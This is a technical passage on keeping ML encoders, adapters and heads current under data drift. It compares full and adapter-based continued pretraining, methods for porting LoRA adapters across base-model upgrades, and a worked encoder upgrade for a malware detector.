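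Sorkhei and colleagues also tried test-time training, in which the head stays fixed and the encoder continues its self-supervised training on the inputs it has to classify. They trained a model on one collection of eye photographs and adapted it to another. Only APLA improved the result more than updating all the weights did. Test-time training needs no new labels, but it depends on the encoder's updated features keeping the meaning that the old head relies on. A malware team using it with masked reconstruction would need a small labelled sample to check the result, since an encoder can get better at filling in an app's missing features without getting better at separating malware from harmless apps.

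#### Segmentation with only a few thousand images

The gains can be small. In *Enhancing Semantic Segmentation with Continual Self-Supervised Pre-training*, Ebouky, Chhatkuli and colleagues (2025) put squeeze-and-expand adapters after every attention layer of an image encoder and trained only those on unlabelled images. Their training objective, GLARE, encourages consistent representations of whole images, regions and small patches across altered copies of the same image. They then fine-tuned the model to label every pixel and measured mIoU, the average overlap between predicted and true regions, on a 100-point scale.

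With 2,522 to 20,000 unlabelled images, GLARE raised mIoU by 0.2 to 0.6 points on four datasets. The largest gains were on street scenes (74.7 to 75.3) and satellite images (50.9 to 51.5). Refreshing the encoder on satellite images changed mIoU on the other three datasets by between −0.2 and +0.3 points. Because labelled fine-tuning followed every refresh, a frozen design would probably gain more than these results suggest, and the results don't show whether an old head would still work.

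### Continued pretraining of all weights

Updating every weight lets the encoder adapt more freely to new data but increases the risk of losing what it learned earlier. Ebouky and colleagues compared full updates with adapter updates on the satellite images, using three training objectives. Without a refresh, the model scored 50.9.

| Objective for the refresh | All weights | Adapters only |
|---|---|---|
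| UDI, the encoder's original objective | 50.4 | 51.1 |
| FLSL | 50.9 | 49.0 |
| GLARE | 12.7 | 51.5 |

Updating all the encoder's weights never improved on the starting model, and one such update ruined it. A collection of 2,522 images is probably too small to retrain a whole encoder safely. Training only adapters was not always safe either. When Ebouky and colleagues continued training a DINO-pretrained encoder with the same objective, mIoU fell from 50.3 to 28.4 with adapters and to 28.7 with all weights, both below the 29.8 of a randomly initialised network. Any refresh therefore needs the same test on held-out data as an ordinary update.

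The clearest evidence on later data comes from text. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* continued training Llama 3.2, a language model with 3 billion parameters, on text from after its original training data ended. On questions about the earlier period, the original and all the updated versions scored between 0.530 and 0.537 in macro-F1. On questions about the later period, the results differed:

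| Version | Macro-F1 on later questions | Share of the full update's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.484 | – |
| LoRA, rank 128 | 0.525 | 73% |
| LoRA, rank 256 | 0.534 | 89% |
| All weights | 0.540 | 100% |

The full update brought performance on new questions up to the level on old ones, with no measurable forgetting. LoRA came close only at a high rank, which fits the earlier evidence that it falls short of full fine-tuning in continued pretraining. The text model and the satellite encoder differ in too many ways for this comparison to show exactly when a full update is worth the risk, but the amount and variety of new data are the obvious things to check.

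### A new encoder

When the input format has to change, the only choice is to pretrain again from random weights or download a newer encoder. This also makes sense after several refreshes have failed to narrow the gap to the reference model. Training a large encoder can take thousands of GPU-hours, as the tissue-image encoder did. If old kinds of input still arrive, the pretraining data should include old windows as well as new ones, because an encoder trained only on recent apps may represent a returning malware family badly.

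A newer encoder may improve accuracy only slightly once the team has rebuilt everything that depends on it, while an upgrade that loses the adapter can lower accuracy by far more. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Heirloom* for language models on phones, where a LoRA adapter learns how one user tags films and the phone's maker periodically replaces the base model. With 19 users, they tested three upgrades, two within the Qwen family of models and one within Phi. With adapters retrained on the users' own labels, the new base models were 2.4, 2.3 and 0.1 points more accurate than the old ones. With only the maker's general adapter, they were 15.4, 12.1 and 13.7 points less accurate.

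### What stops working when the encoder changes

A new encoder's output can contain the same information as the old one's, arranged differently. Suppose the old encoder outputs z = (u, v), where u and v are independent and each is equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label equals u, and the head uses only the first number. If the new encoder outputs (v, u), the same head uses v and is right only half the time.

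The drift scores fail too. If u is 1 for 40% of apps and v is 1 for 10%, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the old and new representations is 0.3 for each number, although no app has changed. The team needs to revisit everything it has stored that depends on the old representation.

| Stored item | Problem with a new encoder | What to do |
|---|---|---|
| Head, class averages and adapter after the encoder | They read numbers whose meaning has changed | Refit them |
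| LoRA or adapters inside the encoder | They correct weights that no longer exist in that form | Retrain them or carry them over |
| Input adapter | It learned which changes the old encoder needed | Test it unchanged, then retrain if necessary |
| Correction to the finished prediction | It fits the old model's errors | Refit it |
| Cached representations | They can't be mixed with new ones | Compute them again from the original inputs |
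| Drift baselines and alarm thresholds | Distances now include the change of encoder | Compute them again |

A light refresh causes the same problems to a smaller degree, so the team should repeat these steps after one as well.

If the old head must keep working for a few days, the team can run both encoders on the same stored inputs and fit a matrix M and constant terms b so that M·z_new + b is as close as possible to z_old. The old head then runs on M·z_new + b. For representations of 64 numbers, M and b have 4,160 parameters in total, and fitting them takes no labels. At best this reproduces the old encoder's information, so it is only a temporary measure.

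### Carrying adapters over to a new model

A LoRA adapter will load onto an updated model if the weight matrices have the same shapes. *PortLLM* (2024) argues that after continued pretraining a team can simply copy it:

θ′ + Δ′ ≈ θ′ + Δ

Here θ′ is the updated model's weights, Δ is the old adapter's correction, and Δ′ is the correction that retraining would produce. According to *PortLLM*, the approximation holds even if the provider updated all the weights.

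Later tests of copying adapters were less favourable. In *ReLoRA*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) continued pretraining Llama 3.1 on four kinds of text in turn and copied an old adapter onto each version. The copy always worked less well than on the original model, though better than no adapter. Chen and colleagues tested one Qwen upgrade that kept the same structure and changed only the weights and the encoding of word positions. A copied adapter was 7.2 points less accurate on the new model than on the old one, did worse for 18 of 19 users, and got 23% of the previously correct answers wrong. Starting retraining from the copy did not help.

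#### Adjusting the copy

Xu and colleagues look for a better starting point by weighting two corrections:

start = α · (change in the base model) + β · (old adapter)

Plain copying corresponds to α = β = 1. On a news-classification task, that setting scored 35.6%, while α = 0.6 and β = 1.9 scored 77.2%. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, plain copying scored 52.4%, while α = 0.3 and β = 1.8 scored 73.4%. In both cases, the best starting point used less of the base model's change and nearly doubled the old adapter.

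After the search, ReLoRA trains the adapter with a penalty that keeps it close to the starting point, then relaxes the penalty. Xu and colleagues report that it reaches the required quality up to 8.9 times faster than the methods they compared it with. Their motivating example is a provider with 2,000 adapters that each take four GPU-hours to retrain, or 8,000 GPU-hours for every update of the base model. A team with one adapter and head of 2,258 parameters can retrain both in seconds once it has the new representations, so it has little reason to reuse the old weights.

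Carrying weights over is harder when the new model has a different structure. From Qwen3 to Qwen3.5, for example, the number of layers falls and three-quarters of the attention layers change type. *LoRASuite* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) matches the layers and attention heads of the two models and converts the adapter with a matrix computed from the models' weights. When Chen and colleagues tried this on the Phi upgrade, accuracy was 8.9%, compared with 26.3% for the new model with no adapter. They had to write their own version because the released code did not support those models, so their implementation may be at fault.

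PorTAL, a method from Ramp Labs, the research group of a financial software company, learns a description of each task that does not depend on the base model, plus a small component for each model that turns the description into LoRA weights. For a new model, only that component needs training. Ramp Labs reports that this recovered about 98% of LoRA's gain on a larger Qwen3 model and 94% on a model from another family, while Cross-LoRA, which converts adapters without training data, recovered about 14%.

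#### Using the old model as a teacher

The best reason to carry knowledge over is that the old labels may be gone, for instance because privacy rules required the team to delete them. Heirloom transfers what the old model does instead of its weights:

1. Run the old model, with its adapter, on stored inputs that no longer have labels, and record its probability for each possible answer.
2. Remove the old model from memory and load the new one.
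3. Train a new adapter until the new model gives nearly the same probabilities.

The new adapter learns the probability the old model gives to each tag. If the old model gives a film a 60% probability of "dark comedy" and 40% of "violence", the adapter learns both numbers. Chen and colleagues found that learning the full probabilities gave 1.8 to 3.3 points more accuracy than learning only the top answer. The table shows accuracy on film tagging.

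| Method | Qwen, 2 billion | Qwen, 4 billion | Phi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model before the upgrade | 54.3% | 58.9% | 57.0% |
| New model, maker's general adapter | 38.9% | 46.7% | 43.3% |
| New model, Heirloom without labels | 56.2% | 59.5% | 56.7% |
| New model, retrained with labels | 56.7% | 61.2% | 57.2% |

Heirloom kept the old model's accuracy on all three upgrades with a median of 83 stored films per user. It works this well partly because the old adapter trained on those same films, so the old model's answers nearly reproduce the deleted labels. With invented film descriptions instead, its accuracy ended 1.3 to 2.2 points below the old model's.

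Keeping many unlabelled inputs can work better than keeping fewer labelled ones. In predicting a user's product ratings, Heirloom reached 74.5% with 450 unlabelled reviews, while retraining on 128 labelled reviews reached 73.8%. Labels helped more in headline writing, where retraining beat Heirloom for nine of ten users on each upgrade. *UpgradeBench* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) also found that retraining on stored inputs relabelled by an old model can come close to retraining on the true labels.

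These experiments split each user's history at random, not by date, so they don't measure drift. Under drift, a teacher passes on its mistakes, just as pseudo-labels do. A team should therefore use true labels for the new window, and the old model's predictions only for old inputs whose labels have been lost.

### A worked upgrade

Suppose a team has pretrained a new encoder for its malware detector. The team still has the original apps, a recent window of labelled apps, and a memory set with apps from every past window.

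1. **Run both encoders in parallel.** The old detector continues to make the decisions, and the new one processes the same incoming apps without affecting anyone. This roughly doubles the computation for predictions during the trial.
2. **Encode the stored data again.** At the earlier speed of 50 trillion multiplications a second, a million images take about 27 minutes with the 307-million-parameter DINOv3 model. Each cached representation should carry the version of the encoder and feature scaling that produced it, so that nobody mixes the two sets.
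3. **Compute new drift baselines.** The reference sample and the recent windows both have to go through the new encoder before the team sets its alarm thresholds again.
4. **Refit the head, then the adapter and head.** The team should also choose new training settings. In Chen and colleagues' film tests, reusing the old adapter's settings left the new models 2.3 to 5.1 points below the old ones, whereas settings chosen afresh put them 0.1 to 2.4 points above. Repeating the fit several times also helps, since two identical retraining runs for the same user differed by 2 to 3 points on average.
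5. **Compare both detectors on the newest window and the memory set.** The new encoder's pretraining data must not include either, or its scores will be too high.
6. **Switch, and keep the old system.** The team stores the old encoder, scaling, adapter, head and baselines together, because none of them is useful without the others.

Average accuracy is not enough for step 5. Chen and colleagues also use the negative flip rate, the share of the old model's correct answers that the new model gets wrong. Suppose the old detector is right on 450 of the 500 apps in the memory set, and the new one gets 18 of those 450 wrong and 15 of the other 50 right. Accuracy falls from 90.0% to 89.4%, and the negative flip rate is 4%. If the two detectors were equally accurate, a split of 18 to 15 or worse would occur more than a third of the time, so the lower accuracy is weak evidence of forgetting. The 18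 apps are still worth checking, because they may all belong to one family.

Step 1 reduces the number of labels needed to measure the difference in accuracy on live data. Analysts need to label only the apps on which the two detectors disagree, because their accuracy is the same on the rest. Suppose they disagree on 6% of incoming apps and analysts label a random 200 of these. If the new detector is right on 130 (65%) and the old one on the other 70 (35%), the new detector is more accurate overall by 6% × (0.65 − 0.35) = 1.8 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 0.8 points. Labelling apps at random would take about 3,600 labels to reach the same precision.
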